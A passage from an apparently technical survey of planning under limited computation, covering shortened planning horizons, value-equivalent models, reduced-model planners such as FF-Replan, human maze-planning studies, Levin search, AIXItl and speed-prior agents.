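Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that this can improve the agent's decisions even when computation is free. Suppose the agent estimates its model from n observations of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with γ instead of the true discount factor γ_eval is at most

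R(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² · √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n).

Here R is the largest reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies (rules that give an action for every state) that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which falls as the horizon gets longer. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which rises with the horizon and falls as the agent collects more data.

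Π is in the formula because a longer horizon gives the agent more policies to choose from. If γ is zero, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal, provided there are no ties. As γ approaches one, at least A^(S−2) policies can be optimal. With ten states and two actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, errors in the model are more likely to make a bad policy look best, much as a flexible curve can fit the noise in a small dataset.

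The bound is too loose to use for choosing a planning horizon. For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone allows the agent to lose 90% of the largest possible total reward. But experiments support the general pattern. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions and gave a planner between 5 and 50 short records of experience. The planner computed the best policy for its estimated model exactly, so there was no search error. Although the true discount factor was 0.99, the best one for planning averaged less than 0.65, a horizon of about three steps. The best discount factor rose as the planner received more data.

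In another of their experiments, the planner had an exact simulator, so the only error came from limited search. The problem, in which a robot explores a map and samples rocks, was far too large to solve completely. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. A small number of simulations, like a small dataset, covers only part of what could happen, so lucky outcomes can make the planner overrate a plan.

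A planner can learn a suitable horizon from its data. Jiang and colleagues split the data into parts, planned with a model built from some of them, and evaluated the plan with a model built from the rest. Choosing the horizon this way came close to the best fixed horizon at every amount of data they tried.

Knowledge from similar tasks also makes longer plans worthwhile. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) let an agent combine this knowledge with data from its current task. The more weight the agent gave to accurate prior knowledge, the further ahead it could usefully plan.

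The pattern also appears with neural networks. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of an already trained system on four control tasks, and the best horizon for each was between 6 and 14 steps. Extending the horizon to 20 steps reduced performance on three tasks by 8.8% to 85.8%, while planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation.

When the model is accurate and planning is exact, the only benefit of a short horizon is less computation, and the plan may be worse. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, studies which features of the environment limit this risk. Using a single horizon for the whole environment may also waste computation. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that an agent may need to look far ahead only because of a handful of states, and suggests choosing the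 horizon separately for each state.

Unlike an agent whose speed prior leads it to expect an early end of the world, an agent that shortens its planning horizon still values distant rewards. It can start planning for them once its model or computer improves.

### Which details a model can leave out

A model can be wrong about many things without harming the agent's plans. Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building where one room has a television. A complete model would have to predict what is on the screen. A much smaller model that covers only the rooms and doors leads to the same deliveries, so it has no model error for this purpose.

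Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea precise. Many planning methods start with a rough guess v of how good each state is, and improve it by repeatedly replacing the value of a state with the average of

r + γ·v(next state),

where r is the immediate reward. The model supplies the probabilities for this average. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every policy and every function in those sets. If the robot's value functions depend only on which room it is in, the small model is value equivalent to the complete one.

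Adding policies or functions to the sets leaves fewer equivalent models. With ten states and two actions, a transition model has 180 free numbers. If it has to agree with the true model for two independent policies and five independent functions, at most 100 remain free. With ten independent functions, only the true model is left. An agent that might have to pursue any goal therefore can't leave anything out of its model, while one with a few known goals may be able to leave out a lot.

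The model that best fits the data can be the wrong one for planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent to the true one, even when the agent could have chosen one that is. In the television example, if each picture contains a million bits, predicting it slightly better can improve the likelihood far more than learning which doors stick. An agent with limited memory would then use most of that memory to predict the television. A prior over programs has the same tendency, because it scores hypotheses by how well they predict all the data.

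Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to maximise likelihood. They used three small tasks, including moving through four connected rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and the advantage was especially large when the models had little capacity.

The difficulty is knowing in advance which policies and functions will matter. Grimm and colleagues suggest using the value functions the agent can represent, since it can't use finer distinctions. This works for a fixed task, but the delivery robot's small model won't help if somebody later asks it what was on television.

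Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, consider an agent that can't even learn an exactly value-equivalent model. Their example is an environment made of many independent parts, in which the n-th part gives a reward of at most 1/n. If there are a million parts and each gives its maximum, an agent that learns only the first 1,000 can get 52% of the total. A standard learning algorithm would try to learn all million parts, however little reward each one gives.

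Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm keeps the agent's beliefs about the full environment and uses them to look for a simplified one. The simplified environment should retain as few bits of information about the true one as possible while keeping the expected planning error below a chosen limit. The agent then tries to learn and act well in this simplified environment, and computes a new one as its beliefs change. They prove a bound on the agent's total loss in two forms, one for an agent that uses the simplest model with an acceptable loss and one for an agent that uses the best model its capacity allows.

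These bits measure how much the agent has to learn about its environment, whereas the program length in Levin complexity measures how much it takes to write the model down. Neither measures how long the model takes to run, so a simplified environment could still be too slow to plan with. But unlike S_Kt, this approach chooses a planning model by its effect on decisions.

### Does competence require an accurate model?

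Several recent theorems seem to point the other way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of long-term goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Their agent fully observes an environment with finitely many states. For every goal made of up to n steps, it succeeds with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

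√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a transition happens half the time and the agent has δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for 100-step goals and 0.024 for 1,000-step goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed 70% of the time. Before making 100 attempts, the robot must commit to either at most k successes or more than k. It should choose "more than k" when k is small and switch at around k = 70. An observer who finds the switching point can infer the success rate from the robot's choices alone.

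Goals that span many attempts require an accurate model because small errors add up. Suppose a robot bets on whether it will succeed more than k times, and its model puts its success rate at 52% when the true rate is 50%. With 100 attempts and k = 51, the robot bets that it will and wins 38% of the time, while the opposite bet would win 62%. With 10,000 attempts and k = 5,100, it makes the same bet and wins 2% of the time, while the opposite bet would win 98%. An agent that has to win such bets can't rely on a model with an error of 0.02, however fast the model is.

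The theorem is consistent with the results on value equivalence. An agent that has to succeed at every goal of a certain length needs a model that is right about every common transition, just as only the true model is equivalent for all policies and functions. The theorem has exceptions that fit the results on planning horizons. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that depend only on the next state without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Even for longer goals, the agent needn't learn rare transitions. If a transition happens one time in 1,000, the bound for 100-step goals allows an error almost five times as large as its probability.

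Real agents often succeed at some goals and fail completely at others, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The researchers could still recover an accurate model from the agents on average, and the model became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

Later work weakened the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random and don't observe everything, and requires them to be competent at far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average. If such an agent can't observe the full state, its memory must distinguish between situations that lead to clearly different results on the tests. Nayebi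 adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that choose each action deterministically from the current state and the goal. For any fixed fraction of the best possible performance, an agent of this kind that isn't optimal will fall below that fraction on some sufficiently long goal. Lu and colleagues therefore study agents that do well only at goals that test one particular transition. Such an agent must be accurate about that transition, but it can be completely wrong about others. For a transition that happens half the time, goals of 100 steps and δ = 0.01, the error is at most 0.008, compared with 0.071 in the original theorem. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows about a transition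 but can't discover an unknown probability.

These theorems also don't specify how the agent stores its knowledge. An accurate model could be a short program, like the rules of chess, or a large collection of precomputed answers, like an endgame table, so the theorems give no reason to prefer the shortest model.

The theorems show only that good performance implies knowledge, not the converse. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that plans badly may know more than its choices show. In the example with two actions, an agent with the exact model and 100 seconds to plan chooses wrongly 31% of the time. An observer might conclude that the agent knows little about its environment, when it just had too little time to use its knowledge.

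## What happens when real planners and people use simplified models?

In experiments with a fixed time limit, planners with simplified models have often beaten planners with accurate ones. Simplified models work best on problems where the agent can recover from a surprise, and work badly when an event missing from the model can make the goal permanently unreachable. People also plan with simplified models, but the evidence comes mostly from experiments where they could look again at whatever they had left out.

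### Planning as if nothing will go wrong

FF-Replan won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004, by planning as if outcomes were certain. Every planner received a full description of each problem, including the probabilities of each action's possible results. Yoon, Fern and Givan explain in *FF-Replan* that their planner assumed each action would always have its most likely result. It passed this simplified problem to FF, a fast existing planner for problems without chance. It followed FF's plan until an action had a different result, then called FF again from the new situation.

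Each planner had 15 minutes for 30 attempts at a problem. FF-Replan reached the goal in 414 of its 600 attempts at 20 problems, and 360 of those successes came from 14 problems about stacking blocks or delivering boxes. On the same 14 problems, no other entry that worked without learning or human hints succeeded in more than 150 of 420 attempts. In these problems, an agent that drops a block or takes a wrong turn needs a few extra actions but can always carry on.

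FF-Replan did much worse on a problem about flat tyres. A driver can take either of two routes, and only one has spare tyres along the way. A flat tyre with no spare ends the trip. FF-Replan's model left out flats because they are unlikely, so nothing in it favoured the route with spares. FF-Replan arrived in 7 of 30 attempts, while another planner arrived in all 30. In a second version of the problem, the driver can call for a spare at a penalty, so a flat need not end the trip. FF-Replan arrived every time in that version, even though its model still left out flats.

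FF-Replan failed all 30 attempts at another problem for a different reason. To finish each stage of a journey, the traveller has to repeat an action that has a very small chance of working each time. The most likely result is that nothing happens, and FF-Replan's model includes only the most likely result, so in the model the traveller never arrives.

Yoon and colleagues later tested a version that turns every possible result of an action into a separate action, so the planner can in effect choose which result it gets. This version completed the journey every time and succeeded in 532 of the 600 attempts overall. It still arrived in only 7 of 30 attempts at the tyre problem, because it planned as if it would never get a flat.

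The same version would have won the 2006 competition. Its success rate averaged 77% across the nine kinds of problem, compared with 54% for the official winner. But its plans could be very inefficient. On a ball-catching problem, its successful attempts took 588 actions on average and the winner's took 20, although the two didn't solve the same set of problems.

All the planners had the same information and the same time, so FF-Replan's advantage came from how it used its computation. Part of that advantage may have come from FF's very good search method rather than from the simplified model. In a problem where blocks can explode and destroy whatever is underneath them, the two versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 attempts. Every other planner failed every time, including those that took the probabilities into account, so an accurate model didn't guarantee success either.

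### Allowing for a few surprises

After FF-Replan's success, some researchers suggested that fast replanning might be enough for planning under uncertainty. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, responded by describing a class of "probabilistically interesting" problems on which replanning can do badly. Later competitions used more problems of this kind.

One improvement is to decide in advance how chance events will turn out, plan for that future with a fast planner, and repeat this for many random futures. The agent then takes the action that does best overall. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, found that this beat FF-Replan on many problems. Unlikely events appear in some of the futures, in proportion to their probability. But the planner is given each future in advance, so it can avoid a road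 where a tyre will burst, which a real driver could not foresee. The method therefore underestimates how hard the goal is to reach.

In *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2019) instead limit the number of surprises the planner considers. They divide each action's outcomes into normal ones and exceptions, and the model allows at most k exceptions in any one course of events. The 2004 version of FF-Replan is the case with one normal outcome per action and k = 0.

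Suppose a plan has 20 actions, each with one normal result and a 5% chance of one exception. The full model has 2^20, or about a million, possible sequences of results. With k = 0 the planner considers only one, which has a 36% probability. With k = 2 it considers 211, with a combined probability of 92%. Even k = 1 would include flat tyres in the driver's model and give the planner a reason to take the route with spares.

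If more than k exceptions occur, the agent has to replan. Pineda and Zilberstein found that allowing either some exceptions or more than one normal result per action could improve on FF-Replan's approach. They also found that the most likely result isn't always the best one to keep. The journey that FF-Replan could never complete is an extreme example of this.

### Full detail near danger

Replanning can itself be dangerous. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot on a pavement that has a 10% chance of sliding into the street when it moves fast and a 2% chance when it moves slowly. If the robot's model leaves out sliding and the robot slides, it will have to stop in traffic to replan.

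Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use the full model wherever the agent has at least a 25% chance of reaching a state in which replanning is unsafe, and assume the most likely result everywhere else. The agent estimates these chances from 30 sample problems, and a person has to describe the unsafe states beforehand. They tested this on electric car charging, using data from a university campus, and on standard racing and sailing problems, running each problem 100 times. The table shows the averages for each kind of problem.

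| Problem | Model | Unsafe states entered without a plan | Extra cost compared with the best plan | Planning time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging | most likely result only | 16.0 | 34% | 40% |
| Car charging | full detail near danger | 0 | 8% | 30% |
| Racing | most likely result only | 23.6 | 33% | 99% |
| Racing | full detail near danger | 6.1 | 7% | 97% |
| Sailing | most likely result only | 38.0 | 68% | 91% |
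| Sailing | full detail near danger | 4.1 | 4% | 86% |

The mixed model kept most of the time savings and was much safer. On average, it also did better than a model with two results for every action, so putting detail in the right places helps more than adding a little everywhere. On one racetrack, though, the mixed model entered 17 unsafe states without a plan, compared with about 12 for the two-result model.

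These results are about limited computation, because the agent had the full model and could have used it throughout. However, the method only works if someone knows in advance which states are unsafe, and it depends on the 25% threshold. The robot on the pavement might fall below that threshold even when it moves fast, and then its model would still leave out the slide into the street.

### Guarantees for robots with imperfect sensors

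A robot that can't observe its position directly has to predict its future sensor readings as well as its movements. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues derived a bound on how far off the robot's reward estimates can be when it uses a simplified model of its sensor. They tested the bound in a simulated arena where the robot has to reach a gate without hitting a wall. The robot's position readings are accurate near any of six beacons and noisy elsewhere. The detailed model of the readings near a beacon combines 1,126 bell curves, while the simplified model uses one.

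The robot did 100 trials with each model, always running 500 simulations per planning session. Planning was much faster with the simplified model, even though the robot was also calculating the error bound. Because the number of simulations was the same, the experiment measured the time saved, but not how much better the robot could have planned by using that time for more simulations.

Lev-Yehudi and colleagues also compared the robot's choices with those of a cautious robot, which picks the action with the highest value after subtracting the possible error. The two often chose differently, mainly in the first seven steps. The cautious robot tended to avoid the beacons because the two sensor models disagree there. But a robot can locate itself best near the beacons, so this caution can leave it less certain of its position. The comparison doesn't show how often the simplified and detailed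 models led to different actions.

Barenboim and Indelman (2025), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, simplify the problem by considering only some of the possible states and observations. For a version that leaves out only observations, they prove that the error in a plan's estimated value is at most

R · Σ (1 − c_k), summed over the future steps k.

Here R is the largest possible reward or loss in one step, and c_k is the probability that everything observed up to step k is among the observations the planner considered. If the planner covers 99% of the probability at each step, c_k is 0.99^k, and the error over ten steps is at most 0.53R. If it covers 90%, the error is at most 4.1R.

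The planner can calculate this limit without examining the cases it left out, because it assumes they are as bad as possible. FF-Replan instead assumed that missing cases never happen. The guarantee holds with certainty, whereas the one for the simplified sensor model holds only with high probability. But it requires a correct value of R, and if one rare disaster makes R very large, the limit may be too loose to be useful. Barenboim and Indelman also report that choosing actions by their guaranteed values sometimes gave better results than the original planning algorithm.

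Some planners use a simplified model only to save time and still choose the same plan as they would with the full model. *Online POMDP Planning via Simplification* (Sztyglic and Indelman, 2021) presents such a planner for robots whose goals include reducing uncertainty about their position. The robot represents its possible positions as a large set of sample points, and calculating its uncertainty from all of them is slow. The planner instead uses some of the points to calculate upper and lower limits on the value of each action. If one action is worth between 6 and 8 and another between 3 and 5, it can discard the second without calculating either value exactly. If the ranges overlap, it adds more points. Sztyglic and Indelman report a substantial speedup with no loss of quality. The method saves the least time when actions have similar values, because the planner then needs nearly all the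 points to tell them apart.

### When the agent has to learn its model

The planners discussed so far had an accurate model and chose to use a simpler one. An agent that learns from experience has another reason to prefer a simple model, because simple models need less data. This makes it harder to tell whether a simple model helps by saving computation or by making up for missing knowledge.

In *Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning*, Keramati, Whang and colleagues (2018) compared agents in two small video games. They gave every agent the right kind of model, so that any differences came from how the agents planned and explored. In a modified version of Pong with a fixed number of simulations, an agent that planned with its single best guess about the game did better than one that averaged over many possible models. The averaging agent would have planned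 optimally with unlimited simulations, but averaging makes the search much larger. With four actions, five candidate models and a plan of five steps, the search could have 3.2 million branches instead of 1,024.

The best agent used one model and added a bonus for situations it had rarely tried. In a small version of the game *Pitfall!*, it learned to reach the reward consistently after 5 games on average, while the averaging agent took 11. An agent that bases its beliefs on a mixture of programs may likewise do better by planning with only one of them when it has little time, even if the mixture gives the best predictions.

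In the full version of *Pitfall!*, Keramati and colleagues' agent had to learn its model. It looked for the simplest rules that predicted each object's movement almost with certainty. If an object's movements still looked random, the agent considered more of the object's history. It also learned to wait briefly after some actions, until their effects became predictable. It achieved a positive score within 50 games, which almost no other learning system had done without human demonstrations. But it learned this quickly partly because Keramati and colleagues had told it how to recognise objects and which features might matter. They also warn that errors built into a simple model could limit how well the agent eventually plays.

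DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, left out even more. It learned to predict rewards, good moves and the likely result of a game, without having to predict what would appear on the screen. How far to rely on a learned model is still a problem for more recent systems. The 2026 HaM-World experiments varied only how far ahead the system planned, so they don't show whether a faster, less accurate network would have made better use of the same computing time.

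### What people leave out of a maze

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021, later published in *Nature*) examines how people simplify a problem they can see in full. In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Each maze had a black cross in the middle and seven other obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

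Ho and colleagues' theory is that people plan with the set of obstacles c that maximises

U(plan made with c) − |c|,

where U is how well the plan works in the real maze and |c| is the number of obstacles in the set. Suppose each step in the maze costs one point. If leaving out an obstacle would lead to a detour of three steps, a planner should include it, because that costs only one point. If the obstacle is in a corner that no sensible route goes near, the planner should leave it out.

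People were generally more aware of the obstacles that they should include according to the theory. They might just have noticed whatever was close to their path, so Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. In one test with these mazes, 78 people planned their route, moved with the obstacles hidden, and then said which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. When the researchers combined it with ten other predictors, based on search methods and visual cues, removing the theory worsened the fit to the answers more than removing any other predictor.

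People could see the whole maze while they planned, so they left obstacles out of their mental maps to save effort, not because they lacked information. The penalty |c| resembles a penalty on program length, as Ho and colleagues point out, but it applies to the map a person plans with and doesn't lower the probability that an obstacle exists.

The theory doesn't explain how people find the best set of obstacles. To know how much leaving out an obstacle would worsen their plan, they would have to plan with the complete maze, which is the work they are trying to avoid. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people add obstacles as they need them. A person starts with an almost empty mental map, imagines moving a step, looks at what lies just ahead and adds anything in the way. Obstacles that haven't mattered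 for a while may drop out again.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine of the earlier maze experiments and highlighted three. In one, a memory test, their just-in-time account and Ho and colleagues' account fitted about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 between predictions and answers. The just-in-time account fitted better in the other two, where people had to move the mouse over an obstacle to see it. Its correlations were 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for Ho and colleagues' account. People began these two experiments without knowing where the obstacles were, so their choices reflect a search for information as well as limits on planning.

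Chen and colleagues also compared planning methods in computer simulations with 40 random mazes. They scored each method on a weighted sum of route length, positions searched (computation) and obstacles in the map (memory), where lower was better, and varied the weights on the last two. The just-in-time planner did best in most cases. Choosing the ideal set of obstacles in advance did best only when computation had no weight and memory had little. When computation had a high weight and memory a low one, including every obstacle did best, because simplifying a model also takes computation, which can outweigh the benefit of a smaller map.

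The just-in-time account also fitted people's behaviour well in a task where they had to predict where a falling ball would land after bouncing off obstacles. In this account, people check for obstacles near the ball's current imagined position. This avoids the mistake made by the program in the bouncing spheres example, which kept checking only the original neighbours. But both tasks suit this method because only nearby objects matter and the scene stays available to check, whereas a driver can't check for a flat tyre that hasn't happened yet.

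### Rare in tests and costly in use

The worst failures of simplified planners happened when the model left out something rare but very harmful. A test can easily miss such a failure. In the 2006 competition, the version of FF-Replan that assumes it can choose each action's outcome succeeded in 82% of its attempts at problems with flat tyres, a large improvement on 7 out of 30. Yoon and colleagues found that many of the new problems didn't require a careful choice of route. On those that did, FF-Replan seemed to have avoided a flat by luck. They suggested that future competitions use a replanner to help design problems that replanning can't solve easily.

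Suppose a simplified model leaves out an event that happens on 1% of trips. If the model saves a minute of planning per trip and the event delays the agent by a whole day, the agent loses more than 13 minutes per trip on average. Yet there is a 74% chance that the event never happens in 30 test trips, so in most tests of this length the simplified model would look better. Even a planner that fails on 5% of trips has a 21% chance of succeeding on all 30.

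A fast model is the better choice when its error is small compared with the differences between the options. This rule is hard to apply because the agent has to know the error, and ordinary test runs may not reveal the most important part of it. An agent that still has the full model can search it specifically for rare disasters, even if the full model is too slow for everyday planning.

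## How can a runtime penalty be built into an agent?

An agent's designer can limit computation in three places. Levin's universal search limits the time spent on each candidate solution, Hutter's AIXItl limits the policies the agent can follow, and AIXI with a speed prior penalises slow hypotheses. Only the speed prior changes the agent's beliefs. All three methods take exponential time, so practical agents use a much smaller class of models or a neural network trained to imitate the ideal predictions.

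### Levin's universal search

Universal search is for problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It works like FAST, but it also tests each output and stops at the first correct one. In the version that Schmidhuber gives, the procedure has three steps:

1. Set a total time limit T, starting at one step.
2. Run every program q for up to 2^(−|q|) · T steps, including the time to check its answer.
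3. If no answer was correct, double T and go back to step 2.

Suppose a program p finds and checks the answer in t steps. According to Hutter, the whole search then takes at most 2^|p| · t steps, even though it isn't given p in advance. As with FAST, the factor 2^|p| depends on the program but not on the size of the problem.

The factor can be enormous. If a 40-bit program solves a problem in a microsecond, the search may take 13 days. On a harder problem that takes the same program a second, the search may take 35,000 years. If the program has 80 bits, about ten characters of text, the search may take 38 billion years even if the program runs in a microsecond.

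In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) suspects that people have efficient, quite general guessing algorithms built in, because people solve problems that blind search never could.

Reusing earlier solutions can reduce the factor. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) works through a sequence of tasks and stores every program that succeeds. On each new task, it spends half its time extending the latest successful program and the other half trying new programs, which can call any of the stored code. If a solution takes 60 bits to write from scratch but only 20 bits with stored code, the search becomes roughly a trillion times faster.

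In an experiment on an ordinary PC, OOPS first learned to print any number of ones followed by the same number of twos, which took about 0.3 days. Within a few more days it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The program solved every version up to 30 discs, the largest of which takes about a billion moves, and would also work for more discs. OOPS had reused code from the first task to change how it searched. Its programming language also helped somewhat, because it included instructions for defining recursive functions.

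Universal search has no bias against slow programs once it has found them, because it only checks whether their answers are correct. But an agent can't quickly check whether an action will lead to the most reward, so it needs another way to compare candidates.

### AIXItl limits the policy

AIXI considers every possible course of action and averages the results over all its hypotheses. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter first tries to make this computable by keeping only hypotheses of at most l bits that run within t steps. The agent still looks ahead through every possible future. With A actions, O possible observations and a horizon of h steps, choosing one action takes on the order of

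A^h · O^h · 2^l · t steps.

Hutter considers the result useless in practice. In chess, it guarantees only that the agent plays better than any brute-force player with time limit t, and such players play very badly.

Hutter therefore moves the limits from the hypotheses to the policies. A policy here is any program that reads the history so far and outputs the next action, so it can use whatever shortcuts it likes instead of searching through every future. In AIXItl, each policy also outputs an estimate of the reward it will earn, and the agent follows the policy with the highest estimate. To stop a policy from winning by exaggeration, AIXItl admits only those with a proof that they never overestimate their expected reward. It works as follows:

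1. Go through all strings of a chosen length l_P and keep those that are valid proofs that some policy never overestimates its reward.
2. Discard any policy longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining policy on the history for up to t steps. If a policy doesn't finish in time, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action proposed by the policy with the highest estimate, observe what happens, and return to step 3.

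The proofs use the expected reward under the length-based prior, which doesn't penalise runtime. A slow hypothesis therefore keeps its full weight, even if no admitted policy has time to run it. Hutter points out that a policy can sometimes take such a hypothesis into account, because a proof may establish how much reward to expect without running the slow program, for example by showing that a longer but faster program gives the same results.

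There can be about 2^l policies, so each action takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. If each policy is 100 bits long and runs for a million steps, a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second needs about 40 billion years per action. The search for proofs happens only once but takes even longer, on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, or about 10^307 for proofs of 1,000 bits.

### What AIXItl's optimality means

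Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any policy within the limits that has a short enough proof. This result compares estimates, not the rewards actually earned. AIXItl would choose a policy that would earn 6 on average and has a provable estimate of 6 over one that would earn 9 but has a provable estimate of only 5. It also ignores good policies whose proofs are too long or don't exist.

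Another problem is that AIXItl chooses a policy afresh at every step, so it may switch partway through a plan to a policy that can't continue it. Hutter notes that it is usually hard to take over a chess game from someone with a different strategy, although changing players between games is fine.

The comparison also gives AIXItl more time, about 2^l · t steps, while its competitors get t. Ideally, an agent would match every policy with a time limit of t while using only t steps itself, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that such an agent may not exist.

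Even with unlimited computation, AIXI maximises expected reward only on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may do better in any particular environment, including the real one.

An agent's prior can prevent it from learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is almost sure that departing from some fixed policy will end all its rewards forever. The agent may then never try anything else, and so never find out that it was wrong. AIXItl would have the same problem if its proofs used this prior, however long its time limit. Making the agent explore is a better remedy than giving it more time. For instance, it could sometimes sample a hypothesis according to its probability and act as if it were true.

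### AIXI with a speed prior

Schmidhuber's AIS keeps AIXI's way of choosing actions but replaces M with S_Fast. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities if S_Fast always assigns the data at least some fixed fraction of their true probability. This guarantee covers fewer environments than AIXI's, which holds for every computable one. It also covers only the results of actions the agent takes, so the agent may remain wrong about the others.

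In return, a nearly optimal agent becomes computable when the horizon is fixed. An algorithm can calculate each action's expected reward to any chosen accuracy under a speed prior, then pick an action that is close to the best. It may not be able to tell whether two actions are exactly tied, but Leike and Hutter regard trying to find out as a waste of resources.

The calculation is still hopelessly slow. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* works out the time for its simplified, fixed-length version of S_Fast. For m time steps, with at most n bits for each action or observation, it is on the order of

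O^m · A^m · (nm)^4 · 2^(nm).

With two actions and two possible observations, at 10^18 operations a second, planning over 20 steps takes about two days and planning over 40 steps takes about 10^17 years.

The factor 2^(nm) comes from computing the prior, and O^m · A^m comes from looking ahead. A speed prior does not reduce the lookahead factor. Even if every probability were already computed, the agent would have to consider about 10^24 futures to plan 40 steps ahead. The full speed priors are also harder to compute than the simplified one, and S_Kt takes doubly exponential time.

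The same paper shows that a quantum computer could compute the simplified prior faster, reducing a factor of 2^n to 2^(n/2) for an n-bit string. The running time would still be exponential, and it would be odd to rely on a quantum computer for an agent whose prior makes large ones very unlikely.

Schmidhuber also sketches an agent that avoids both calculations by giving separate time limits to learning and planning. At each step, it runs two OOPS searches, each for a fixed time. The first looks for a program that predicts the agent's observations better than its current model, and the second uses the best model found so far to look for good actions.

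An example with two boxes shows why the agent needs a model. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box contains 2^n, and the agent may open only one. The left box is better in each of the first nine trials, so an agent that searches only for the policy that would have worked best so far keeps opening it. An agent that has learned the rule switches to the right box in the tenth trial and gets 1,024 francs instead of 1,000.

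In this design, the time limit affects which models the agent finds, but doesn't make a slow model less credible. If a slower program predicts better and fits into the available time, the agent adopts it. I think it makes more sense to apply the limit to the search than to the prior, although the design gives up AIXI's averaging over many hypotheses and has no comparable guarantee.

### Context trees and neural networks

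*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011) presents the best-known practical agent based on AIXI. Veness and colleagues described it as the first demonstration that AIXI's theory could lead to a practical agent. The agent replaces both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts.

It uses context-tree weighting in place of M. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes this as a mixture of models that predict from a limited number of recent symbols, with more weight on simpler models. A context tree specifies how far back to look in each situation. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that bit is a one, but also use the three bits before it if it is a zero. The number of possible trees grows doubly exponentially with their maximum depth, but the algorithm can average over all of them in time proportional to that depth for each new bit.

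The agent replaces the full lookahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far. With more computing time, it can run more simulations.

This agent needs no runtime penalty because every model in its mixture is fast, but it can't represent many short programs. Suppose a machine pays out on every thousandth step and looks the same on all the others. A short program can count to a thousand, but a tree that looks back only 100 steps can't tell whether the last payout was 500 steps ago or 999. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still calls practical approximations to AIXI a key area of interest.

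A neural network can approximate a much richer mixture. Researchers generate random programs, run them, and train the network to predict each next symbol of their output. To predict well, the network has to learn which continuations are most common among programs that fit the output so far. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) describes an earlier such project that limited each program to 1,000 steps and 200 memory cells.

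A fixed limit like this makes the target a time-limited version of M rather than a speed prior. One could train a network on something close to S_Kt by drawing a new time limit for each program, with the probability halving each time the limit doubles. In both cases, most of the computation happens during training, and each prediction afterwards takes relatively little.

Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for a large class of programs, so it is hard to know how close such a network gets to them. The earlier project could compare its networks only with a loose bound based on the length of the program that generated each sequence.

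### Comparing language models with an exact answer

Ozelim and Zenil avoided this problem by using a machine so small that they could run every short program on it. The machine has five instructions, which move left or right along a tape of bits, flip a bit, and begin or end a loop. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, for at most 1,024 steps each, and calculated exact Bayesian predictions from the results.

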